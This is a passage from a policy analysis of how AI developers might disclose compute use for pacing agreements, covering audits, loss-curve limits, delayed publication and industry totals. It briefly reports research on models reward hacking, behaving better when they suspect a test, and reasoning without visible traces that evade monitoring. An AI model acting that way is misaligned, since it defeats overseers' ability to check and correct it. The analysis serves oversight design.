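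The company next converts all its chip-hours to a common unit, such as the hours an H100 would need. An hour on an A100 counts as 312/989, or 0.32, of an hour on an H100 if the two are compared by peak speed. But a chip's relative speed varies with the task, so companies have some freedom in choosing the ratio, and their choice affects the shares. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers from 100,000 H100s. Research takes 71% of its compute if it counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, and 67% if it counts each as 2. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

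AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the work into capability work and everything else. Capability work includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and using models internally for any of these. Work that helps both capability and safety counts as capability work, as it effectively did in Anthropic's snapshot. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

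Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one from a company developing at full speed and one from a company that has slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
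| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capability work, so the share of capability work falls from 66% to 20%. In the full-speed column, research that doesn't improve capability takes 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute, almost the same as Anthropic's 6%. Two companies doing identical work could easily publish 4% and 6% if they divided by different totals.

### Publication and audit

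Companies would publish the shares every two weeks, along with their method, an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. They would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a tenth of the compute in that category was really capability work, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is

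1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the mislabelled part were only 2%, the chance would be 45%, though it would rise with every new report. Someone would still have to recognise that the project is mislabelled, and a bland description could make that difficult.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards who might be liable for a false report to do a good deal of their own checking.

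An independent auditor would verify each disclosure. Lifland divides this into checking that the company used the compute the auditor can see as it claimed, and checking that it isn't using any other compute. The second check is essential because the reported percentages don't account for chips missing from the log. If a company devotes 15% of its 100,000 logged chips to capability work and has another 20,000 hidden chips doing only that work, the true share is 29%. The auditor therefore needs the company's exact total, even if the public never sees it.

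Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a real slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% for capability work could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported. Readers could still be confident that such a company was far below 66%, but not that it had kept to a 15% cap. The 6% is also an estimate for a proposed system, and Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

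### Why other pacing schemes would need the same records

Lifland argues that nearly every pacing scheme short of switching off the chips requires verifying how companies allocate their compute, even if the scheme doesn't mention compute. Suppose companies agree to wait a month before using a new model in their own research. An auditor would have to check that none of a company's internal jobs is running the model, and that the company isn't getting the same research done through its customer-facing service or by renting a competitor's model. A rule requiring approval before large training runs has a similar weakness, because a company could start one on chips that nobody is monitoring.

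Lifland also thinks delaying training runs isn't enough, because researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay and the next run could use all of them at once. Lifland calls this build-up a software overhang, and warns that others could steal or copy the unused methods in the meantime. Slowing the research would avoid this, but only if somebody can verify how much compute the research uses.

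The argument about hidden compute is convincing, and the one about overhang is consistent with Kaplan's view that algorithms have driven most recent progress. But both mainly support an audit. Lifland agrees, calling public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification.

Commercial sensitivity is a more serious problem for fortnightly shares than for an occasional snapshot. In the example with 6,000 safety chips, the safety share falls from 10% to 6% when the large run begins. A rival that assumes the safety team's compute is steady can work out that total research compute has grown by two-thirds and that the new run takes 40% of the new total. A jump in idle compute might mean that new racks have arrived. Rivals can also turn shares into amounts if they can estimate the total from the company's spending. Publishing quarterly averages would blur most of these signals, and the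 company could still show the auditor the fortnightly figures.

Classification is a harder problem. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capability work precisely, but argue that the exact definition matters little as long as nothing outside it can improve capability much. However, training a model to admit when it doesn't know something makes it both safer and more useful, so under their rule a company that cuts capability work would have to cut some of this training too. A looser rule would let companies relabel ordinary research as safety research. Dean and Larsen count such misclassification, along with the use of outside compute, among the attacks that worry them most, because a company can drift into either without anyone deciding to lie. They propose that companies state explicitly that they do neither.

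### A fixed share of a growing total

Josh You estimated that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year. If a company's total compute grew that fast and it kept capability work at 20% of the total, the compute it used for that work would also quadruple each year, but the share it reported would not change. To keep the amount constant, it would have to cut the share to 5% after one year and 1.25% after two.

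The same arithmetic applies to Dean and Larsen's proposed cap of 15%. A company that cuts capability work from 66% to 15% is back at its original amount after

ln(66/15) / ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years

or about 13 months. It does far less capability work than it would have done without the cap, but in compute it is only 13 months behind. This is close to Dean and Larsen's own rough estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself ever faster, by about a year. They think the time would probably not be enough to make AI safe and should go towards agreeing something more durable.

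How much compute matters for the speed of research is itself uncertain. METR, the evaluation organisation, estimated that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's part was less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. One of the models Tadepalli uses is

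software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour includes the work that AI does. If compute quadruples and labour stays the same, progress becomes about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). Cutting capability compute from 66% to 15% of a fixed total would roughly halve the speed. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. If the equation is even approximately right, a report that gives shares without the total leaves out one of the main reasons research is speeding up.

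A company could fix much of this without publishing its total by reporting an index alongside the shares. It would set its first-quarter compute to 100 and report later quarters relative to that. If the index reached 400 a year later, readers could see that capability work, at a constant 20% share, had grown from 20 to 80 on the same scale. Rivals would learn the growth rate, and if a single absolute figure leaked, they could calculate all the others. A pacing promise about total effort probably needs something like this index.

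### Loss curves in private units

OpenAI and Anthropic have already published trends of that sort, although for the quality of their models and not for compute. Both used pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

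loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. If a model gives the correct tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15, as if it were choosing each time among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased November model had 0.732. That step is small in one sense, since the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) rose only from 47% to 48%.

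Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve. According to 机器之心, the loss on that curve fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Anthropic's 0.225 therefore doesn't mean that its models predict text better than OpenAI's. Some texts are much easier to predict than others, and companies split text into tokens differently. A model with a loss of 0.9 per token and five characters per token has a lower loss per character than one with a loss of 0.8 per token and four characters per token.

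Differences in units affect slopes as well as levels. If one company's scale stretches every difference threefold, its curve will look three times as steep. Comparing each company's recent slope with its own earlier one is safer. OpenAI's became about seven times as steep. On the points above, Anthropic's rose from about 0.018 a year up to February 2025 to 0.043 a year from April 2026, making it about two and a half times as steep. This doesn't show that OpenAI is now improving faster because, as gw pointed out, its pretraining had stalled for two years, and any recovery looks steep next to a nearly flat line.

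The bend could also be partly a measurement error. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a similar suspicion from the philosopher Toby Ord, and a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. The blog doubts that the bend is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The tokenisation change came in 2024, so it could distort the earlier part of the curve but can't easily explain a bend in 2026.

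Raschka wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much compute each improvement took. Because the axis shows dates instead, a rival can see that OpenAI is improving quickly but not whether it is using more compute or using compute more efficiently.

The curves still reveal a lot about models that nobody outside the company can test. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which it released later. Anthropic's November model scored 186.3 on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, while Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Rivals and the public now have a fair idea of how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its products. Reports on released models alone would not have given the public this information.

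### A common limit on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's curve in support of the proposal for common limits at which developers would pause. 机器之心 summarises Pachocki's reasons for basing these limits mainly on loss. Loss is a single number that reflects a broad range of abilities, and unlike ordinary tests, it doesn't reach a ceiling. It can give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which some of the risks may arise.

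A common limit needs a common scale, which the two published curves don't provide. Developers could agree on one set of test texts and measure loss per character, but they would have to keep those texts secret to prevent models from training on them. Kaplan's objections would still apply.

His simplest objection is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The capability scores here come from Anthropic's version of the index.

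| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a much stronger model. The three Claude models look identical by loss, although the last scores more than ten points above the first. This objection is hard to answer, and it also counts against using loss as evidence of a slowdown, because a developer's loss curve could go flat while its models kept getting stronger.

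Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure once it limits them. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, which lowers the loss. A developer close to a limit could do less of this, or train towards a somewhat different objective, so that its loss looked worse but the finished model was no weaker. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so a worse loss does the developer almost no harm. To look weak on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching the lie.

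The third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models more dangerous. Developers would put smaller pretrained models through much more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores by cheating. Lorica notes Kaplan's related point that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. As evidence on safety, Kaplan gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. The score falls as the pretrained model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

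Four models from one company are weak evidence for this, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be undergoing a test, so it may have behaved better because of that. OpenAI has contrary evidence that, as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the monitoring models will improve too. It is unclear whether they will improve fast enough, and the first two objections to a loss limit are much stronger than this one.

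Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research and how involved humans remain. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, would test the internal models. Anthropic has already begun working with some, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Fable 5.2 scores three points above GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's index, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. If the lead is real, a limit on capability scores would bind Anthropic before OpenAI, so Kaplan's preference for using these scores is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

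## Publishing the figure late

A developer can publish an exact compute figure late, either a fixed time after some event in training or only once the model is on sale. A longer delay makes the figure less useful to rivals, but it also leaves the other parties to a pacing agreement less able to respond to a breach.

### From plan to report

Suppose a fifth developer, E, joins the agreement to keep every run at or below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and secretly breaks it. E trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, using 7.7 × 10²⁶ in 90 days of pretraining and the rest in 60 days of later training. E releases the model as soon as training ends and reports its compute 30 days later.

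| Day | Stage | What the other parties could do if they knew the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Planning | Persuade E to plan a smaller run |
| 0 to 90 | Pretraining | Stop the run before it passes the limit, or soon after |
| 90 to 150 | Later training | Stop E from making the model more capable |
| From 120 | Internal use of early versions | Keep the model out of E's own AI research |
| 150 | Release | Keep the model off the market, or test it first |
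| 180 | Report | Penalise E and set conditions for its next run |

E's run passes the limit on about day 58, so the report comes four months after the breach. By then, E's researchers have worked with the model for two months. The other parties could demand that E delete the model, but the researchers would keep whatever they had learnt. E may also have moved its pretraining chips to a new run on day 90. If pretraining for that run also takes 90 days, it ends on the day E reports on the first run.

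A late report can still deter. Suppose the breach is worth b to E for each month before the report, E pays a penalty F if the report exposes it, and q is again the chance that a violator escapes exposure. The breach doesn't pay if

(1 − q) × F > b × m

where m is the number of months between the breach and the report. With m at 4 and q at 0.1, the penalty has to exceed about 4.4 months of gains. With a two-year wait it has to exceed about 27 months of gains, and E may doubt that anyone would still collect it. The formula also leaves out whatever advantage E keeps after exposure, which could be large if the model has already helped to build its successor.

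Late figures can also settle arguments about the past. Readers of Anthropic's December 2026 statement had to guess which Claude models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Anthropic published the totals a year later, readers would learn which models did and how far to trust outsiders' estimates of other companies' models.

### Why an old figure is weak evidence

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time for AI task length at about 3.6 months. Task length here means how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. E's report comes 180 days, or 5.9 months, after training began, and over that period task length grows by a factor of

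2^(5.9 / 3.6) ≈ 3.1

A rival gains less from a model's compute total once newer models have overtaken the model. But a party to a pacing agreement is mainly worried about those newer models, which E's figure doesn't describe.

The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's measurements to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in either direction would put the gain over 180 days between 2.8 and 3.5 times.

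The trend is a more doubtful guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal figures from two companies for the length of tasks AI could do at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If progress inside the companies is that much slower, an old compute figure stays sensitive for longer, but it also remains better evidence.

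Compute totals, which have grown about fourfold a year, go out of date too. Suppose the parties are confident that no developer's largest run can grow more than eightfold in a year. A past figure x then rules out a newer run above the limit L for

t = ln(L / x) / ln 8 years

That is about a year for D, which used 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is 161 days for B, 90 days for A and 39 days for C, which used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each report comes 180 days after a run begins, only D's report still shows that the developer's current run is within the limit.

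Rivals lose less from the delay. A rival that expects compute to grow between twofold and eightfold a year can use A's old figure of 3 × 10²⁶ to estimate that A's current run is between 4.2 × 10²⁶ and 8.4 × 10²⁶. That range is precise enough to plan against, but it includes the limit, so it can't show whether A is still under it. When a developer is near the limit, a delay therefore removes the assurance before it is long enough to protect the secret.

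Past conduct still gives some evidence about present conduct. Suppose developers repeat their last behaviour half the time and otherwise decide afresh, with a 15% chance of a breach. A clean report with q at 0.1 then lowers the chance of a breach to 1.7% for the run it describes and to about 8% for the run now under way.

### Release triggers and fixed clocks

Some developers used to publish compute figures when they released a model. In its July 2024 technical paper on Llama 3.1, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain the largest version. Five months later, DeepSeek reported in its V3 paper that training took 2.8 million chip-hours, and that the model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the formula 6 × P × D to the parameter and token counts gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both companies let anyone download the models, so rivals could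 study the design, and a compute total revealed less than it would have for a closed model.

Release is a convenient trigger for publishing the compute total because everyone can see when it happens. But outsiders can also start testing the model at release, so a rival that gets the total at the same time can immediately work out the developer's efficiency.

The bigger weakness is that the developer chooses the date. If E used its model internally for another six months before selling it, the report would come on day 360, by which time task length would have grown almost tenfold. If E never sold the model, it would never have to report. This gap is realistic, since the strongest models on Anthropic's loss chart were unreleased. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use highly capable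 models to automate their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. It sets out what companies should disclose about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, in public documents and in private periodic reports to regulators. Because those reports are periodic, they would come due even if the company released nothing.

Developers closely guard current information about their internal work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that the redactions mattered. It would be better if the redactions also had an expiry date. If Anthropic agreed to restore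 the passages after a year, for example, readers could then judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

With a fixed clock, the report is due a set time after training reaches some point, even if the company keeps the model for itself or abandons it. The clock needs a clear starting point, and the start of a run is easy to dispute because large runs grow out of smaller experiments. It is easier to establish from the logs when a model's cumulative compute passed an agreed number, such as 10²⁶ FLOP.

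The delay also shouldn't be an exact number of days for each model, because rivals could then count back to the day the model crossed the threshold and estimate the size of the cluster, as they could with a prompt threshold report. It would be safer for all developers to report on the same four dates each year. Each report would cover every model that crossed the threshold at least 120 days earlier, or state "none" if there were none. Some figures would then be seven months old, but the date of a report would reveal little. Developers would still have to disclose that an unreleased model existed, which they wouldn't if release triggered the report, but a pacing agreement could hardly work without that disclosure.

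### Telling others before training

Companies can also disclose information before a training run, when other parties have the most time to act. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks before and during training, as appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they could tell others at that stage, including the run's expected start and end dates, its expected compute in FLOP, the cluster's computing power and the model's expected capabilities.

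Governments could use the notice to prepare, and outside testers could keep staff free for when they are needed. Belfield also points out that readers could check the items against one another, because compute, duration, dataset size and capability should be related in known ways. A company that understated one would have to adjust the others to match. After training, readers could compare the plan with the outcome, so a published plan makes a late report harder to fake.

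Rivals can also use the dates and the compute total to estimate the cluster's size. Belfield accepts that competitors could learn about costs and release dates and change their plans. For most of the sensitive items, the paper concludes only that companies must weigh the costs against the benefits. Where public disclosure is too risky, it recommends that companies tell trusted parties, such as their home government, instead. Belfield adds that telling the public or a government shouldn't raise the competition-law concerns that arise when companies share such information privately with selected rivals.

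*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report the compute and design of current and upcoming runs only to government, and give other developers and independent experts information about risks and how to reduce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require developers to notify the government before a frontier run. The threshold would start at 10²⁶ FLOP and rise over time, and only developers that submit to oversight would be allowed to train such models. The burden should be light because, by the paper's estimate, only a few companies will be capable of these runs, and each will do one or two a year.

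The 2023 executive order briefly required early notice of new advanced models to the United States government. Before the order, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the government typically learned of such models only after their public announcement. Revoking the order ended the early notice, although the EU's two-week deadline can still produce it in Europe.

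A figure given in advance is a forecast. A developer may honestly plan a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, see good results and continue to 6 × 10²⁶, so the other parties still need the final total. Telling the developer's own government in advance also does little to reassure a rival in another country, because the rival may not trust that government to object.

### What delay protects in finance

Financial regulators have used delayed disclosure for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects. In the United States, investment managers with at least $100 million in listed shares and similar securities must publish a list of what they held at the end of each quarter, called Form 13F, within 45 days of that date. If a manager files at the deadline, other investors may first see a purchase between 45 days and four and a half months after it happened.

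This seems to be too soon for some hedge funds. Shi (2011), in *The Impact of Portfolio Disclosure on Hedge Fund Performance, Fees, and Flows*, studied 4,024 hedge fund managers, of whom 414 had filed the form at least once. Returns fell by about 4% a year after funds began filing, most abruptly in the first year. Shi found no such drop among funds that crossed the $100 million threshold without having to file, or at alternative thresholds of $80 million and $120 million. This is evidence against the fall being due to growth, or to luck fading after the run of good results that often takes funds over the threshold. The filers' returns also became more like those of funds with the same investment style, as they would if competitors were copying them.

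A later version, *The impact of portfolio disclosure on hedge fund performance* (Shi, 2017), used a different comparison and again found a drop in performance. The drop was concentrated among funds with the most to lose, such as those that disclosed more of their assets or held shares that are hard to trade. It concludes, a little more cautiously than the earlier version, that growth and fading luck can't fully explain the result.

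Managers can ask their regulator, the SEC, to keep particular holdings confidential for longer, usually up to a year. In *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues examined filings from 1999 to 2007 and found that hedge funds' hidden holdings outperformed their disclosed ones by an annual 5.2% to 7.5% over the next 12 months. The funds also took almost three times as long to build up the hidden positions as the disclosed ones. Aragon, Hertzel and Shi (2013), in *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?*, likewise found unusually high returns while positions were confidential. Managers were more likely to request secrecy for thinly traded holdings, where others could buy ahead of them and push up the price.

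Managers would hide their best ideas anyway, so high returns don't prove that secrecy produced them. Requests for secrecy that the SEC refused are better evidence. When the SEC forced a fund to disclose a holding within 180 days, the price of the disclosed shares rose by about 1% on average. When funds disclosed voluntarily after the same delay, Agarwal and colleagues found no significant movement. The information was equally old in both cases, so age alone doesn't make a secret harmless to disclose. The funds that disclosed voluntarily had probably finished buying.

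Delays can also mislead. In August 1997, Warren Buffett's company left its 8% stake in the bank Wells Fargo off its public filing because it had reported the stake confidentially. Investors took the omission to mean that the company had sold the stake, and the bank's shares fell 5.8% in an hour. A developer that postpones a figure should therefore say so, or readers may assume the figure is zero.

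Secrecy is harder to justify when it applies to people with a direct stake. *Does Secrecy Signal Skill?* found that hedge funds that kept information from their own investors did no better than open funds, and did significantly worse than funds with similar strategies during the financial crisis. A developer would likewise find it harder to justify delaying disclosure to its partners in an agreement than to the public.

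The American corporate bond market combines prompt and late disclosure. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-12* (2019), dealers had to report each trade to FINRA, the body that regulates them, within 15 minutes. FINRA published the price at once, but for trades above $5 million in safer bonds it gave the size only as "5MM+". It published the exact size six months after the end of the quarter. A compute scheme could work the same way, with developers promptly reporting the exact figure to a regulator, which would publish a coarse figure at once and the exact one later.

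FINRA also proposed a trial in which it would wait 48 hours before publishing anything about the largest trades. A dealer that buys a large block of bonds has to resell it, and others who see the trade may move the price first. One participant told the advisory committee behind the idea that two days would let a firm pass on 50% of the risk, compared with 30% on the day of the trade. Opponents objected to how much trading the delay would hide. In safer bonds, trades above $10 million were 1.2% of all trades but about a third of the value. Citadel (2019), a trading firm, cited a FINRA estimate that the delay could affect as much as 56% of the volume in safer bonds and 85% in riskier ones.

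Three committee members warned about another distortion from delaying reports of large trades. A dealer might buy $20 million of bonds and immediately resell them to four buyers for $5 million each. The public would see the four customer purchases before the larger sale to the dealer, and might conclude that demand was strong. Delaying only the largest compute figures would mislead readers in a similar way, because they would see the small runs first and think the industry had slowed down.

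FINRA describes an experiment that supports prompt publication for most trades. In April 2003, it began publishing prices for a random selection of medium-grade bonds. Trading costs fell for these bonds compared with the others, except on very large trades. A later proposal to test a 48-hour delay met strong opposition, and Financial Advisor's *Wall Street's Bond Transparency Letters Are Revealing* reported that FINRA seemed to have little choice but to reject it, at least for the moment. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, lets dealers withhold both price and size for three months on the very largest bond trades.

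Under a 2010 law, the US Federal Reserve publishes the names of banks that borrow from its discount window, and the amounts they borrow, about two years after each loan. The discount window lends to banks that need cash quickly. Depositors might rush to withdraw their money if they learnt of a loan the next day, but after two years the bank has usually either recovered or failed.

### Where compute differs

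These delays work because the information stops being sensitive once the fund has finished buying, the dealer has resold the bonds, or the bank has repaid its loan. A compute figure that reveals a developer's efficiency has no obvious date after which it is safe to publish, because a better training method can stay valuable for several generations of models. Rivals' own progress does gradually reduce that value.

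However, a compute total is much harder to copy than a portfolio. A competitor can buy the shares listed in a fund's filing within minutes, but would still have to find the method behind A's compute total. The 4% loss that Shi measured is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would lose.

The FCA gives the largest trades the longest delay because they take longer to resell. Pacing would require the opposite, because other parties need to hear about large training runs soonest. The consequences of delay also differ. An investor who learns of a trade late may get a worse price, but during a two-year delay in publishing compute figures, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow a hundredfold at METR's rate.

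Delays in publishing financial data also keep information mainly from the public. FINRA learns of a bond trade within minutes, and the Federal Reserve knows about its own loans from the start. No comparable body already has AI developers' exact compute totals, so delaying publication would often leave everyone outside the company uninformed.

### Choosing the lag

The right lag depends on how quickly a rival could exploit the figure and how quickly the other parties could respond to it. Count all dates from the start of the run. Let N be the day on which the figure stops being useful to rivals, and R the number of days a rival needs to act on it. Let H be the day by which a response has to take effect, and C the number of days the other parties need to check the figure and agree on what to do. The publication day should then satisfy

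N − R ≤ publication day ≤ H − C

Slow rivals allow earlier publication, because they can't use the figure before it goes stale. Slow partners require it.

Suppose E will replace its model on day 330, after which the old total is of little use. A rival needs 120 days to change its next training run, so E can safely publish from day 210. The other parties want to act before E starts using the model in its own research on day 120, and they need 45 days to respond. They therefore need the figure by day 75, 135 days before E can safely publish it.

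If they only want to be able to penalise E within two years, the deadline moves to day 685, and E can publish at any time from day 210 until then. If they want to stop the model, they need two reports. E could state by day 75 whether it has passed the limit, which tells rivals very little unless the answer is yes, and publish the exact total on day 210. E could also seal the exact figure early and open it later, so that it can't change the number.

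Faster development leaves less time to respond. If every stage of E's project took half as long, the run would pass the limit on day 29 and E would start using the model on day 60. People might still need 45 days to check a figure and negotiate a response. To finish before E used the model, they would have to hear about the breach by day 15, two weeks before it happened, so they would have to rely on E's training plan or agree on the response in advance.

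## Publishing only an industry total

Several developers can send their exact compute figures to one collector, such as an auditor, a trade association or a government statistics office, which publishes only the sum or the average. Readers can then track compute across the industry without learning any one company's figure. But each company in a pacing agreement makes its own promise, and a total is weak evidence about whether any one company is keeping its promise.

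### Adding up the figures

The members first agree on a counting rule, a period and a quantity, such as each developer's largest training run of the year. Each sends its figure to the collector, who looks for missing or implausible entries, adds the figures up, checks that the sum doesn't expose anyone, and publishes it with the number of contributors. (Cryptographic methods can also produce the sum without anyone seeing the individual figures.)

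In the running example, A, B, C and D used 3, 2, 4 and 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The total is 9.6 × 10²⁶ and the average is 2.4 × 10²⁶, less than half the agreed limit of 5 × 10²⁶. But the total and average would be the same if three developers had used 10²⁶ each and the fourth had broken its promise by using 6.6 × 10²⁶.

Let T be the total, n the number of developers, L the limit and m the smallest figure that any of them could have. The total proves that everyone kept the limit only if

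T ≤ L + (n − 1) × m

With m at 10²⁵, that is 5.3 × 10²⁶. The total proves that somebody broke the limit only if it exceeds n × L, or 2 × 10²⁷. A total between those two values, which differ by a factor of almost four, doesn't show whether anybody broke the limit.

An industry total can still make a violation look more likely. In the running example, a reader starts with a 48% chance that at least one of the four developers has broken the limit, and should raise it to 75% after seeing a total of 9.6 × 10²⁶. When figures can vary by a factor of 100, a total this large comes more often from one very big run than from several moderate ones. The chance for each developer rises from 15% to 19%, so all four look worse than if the collector had published nothing.

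The members know more than the public because each can subtract its own figure from the total. Before the total came out, each put the chance of a breach among the other three at 39%.

| Developer | Own figure | The other three together | Chance that one of them broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 × 10²⁶ | 45% |
| B | 2 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 64% |
| C | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 14% |
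| D | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 82% |

The total reassures only C, whose own run accounts for much of it. D becomes fairly sure that somebody cheated and might abandon an agreement that all four had kept. The exact percentages depend on the invented starting beliefs, and members that trusted each other more would react less strongly.

The collector has all four figures, so it could instead publish the number of developers over the limit. A count of zero would show that all four had complied and reveal very little else. If the count were one, the public's estimate of the chance that any given developer was over the limit would rise from 15% to 25%. The violator would not be named, but each of the three compliant developers would know that it was one of the other three.

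### Following the whole industry

A total is much better evidence about the pace of the industry. If training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, the four developers' total should reach about 3.8 × 10²⁷ after one year. If the next total is 1.2 × 10²⁷, their largest runs together have grown by only a quarter. The total may be enough for a government that mainly wants to know how quickly AI is advancing.

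The total may still not show one member's growth if others cut back. If A and C halve their largest runs and B's stays the same, D could increase its own from 0.6 to 4.1 × 10²⁶, almost sevenfold, without changing the total. A sum of largest runs also leaves out experiments and smaller models, as a threshold on single runs does. To follow the pace of research, the collector would have to add up all the compute that members use to improve capabilities.

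Changes in membership also distort the trend. When developer E joins with its run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the total doubles to 1.96 × 10²⁷, even if nobody has trained anything larger than before. The collector could publish the new total both with and without E so that readers could compare the same developers over time, but anyone could then subtract one total from the other to get E's exact figure. Admitting several new members at once or starting a new series would be safer.

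### What members can subtract

If a total covers only two members, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. For example, if only A and C took part, A could subtract its own 3 × 10²⁶ from the total of 7 × 10²⁶ to get C's figure of 4 × 10²⁶. With four members, any three that share their figures can work out the fourth's.

Business ties between developers make subtraction easier. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic rents chips from Google and has rented SpaceX's whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Google and SpaceX both have AI labs that compete with Anthropic. If the collector published the industry's total computing capacity, each could subtract from it both its own chips and those it rents to Anthropic.

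Statistical agencies face the same problem when they publish, for example, the sales of an industry with only a few firms. They use three main tests to decide whether a total is safe to publish.

The simplest is a minimum number of contributors, often three. A dominance test withholds the total if the largest one or two contributors account for too much of it. The p-percent test withholds it if one contributor could estimate another's figure too closely. The second-largest contributor is usually best placed to estimate the largest, since it can subtract the most. If x₁ and x₂ are the two largest figures, the total fails when

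(T − x₁ − x₂) / x₁ < p

For example, A can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that C used at most 6.6 × 10²⁶. That is 65% more than C's true figure, so the total passes for any p up to 65%.

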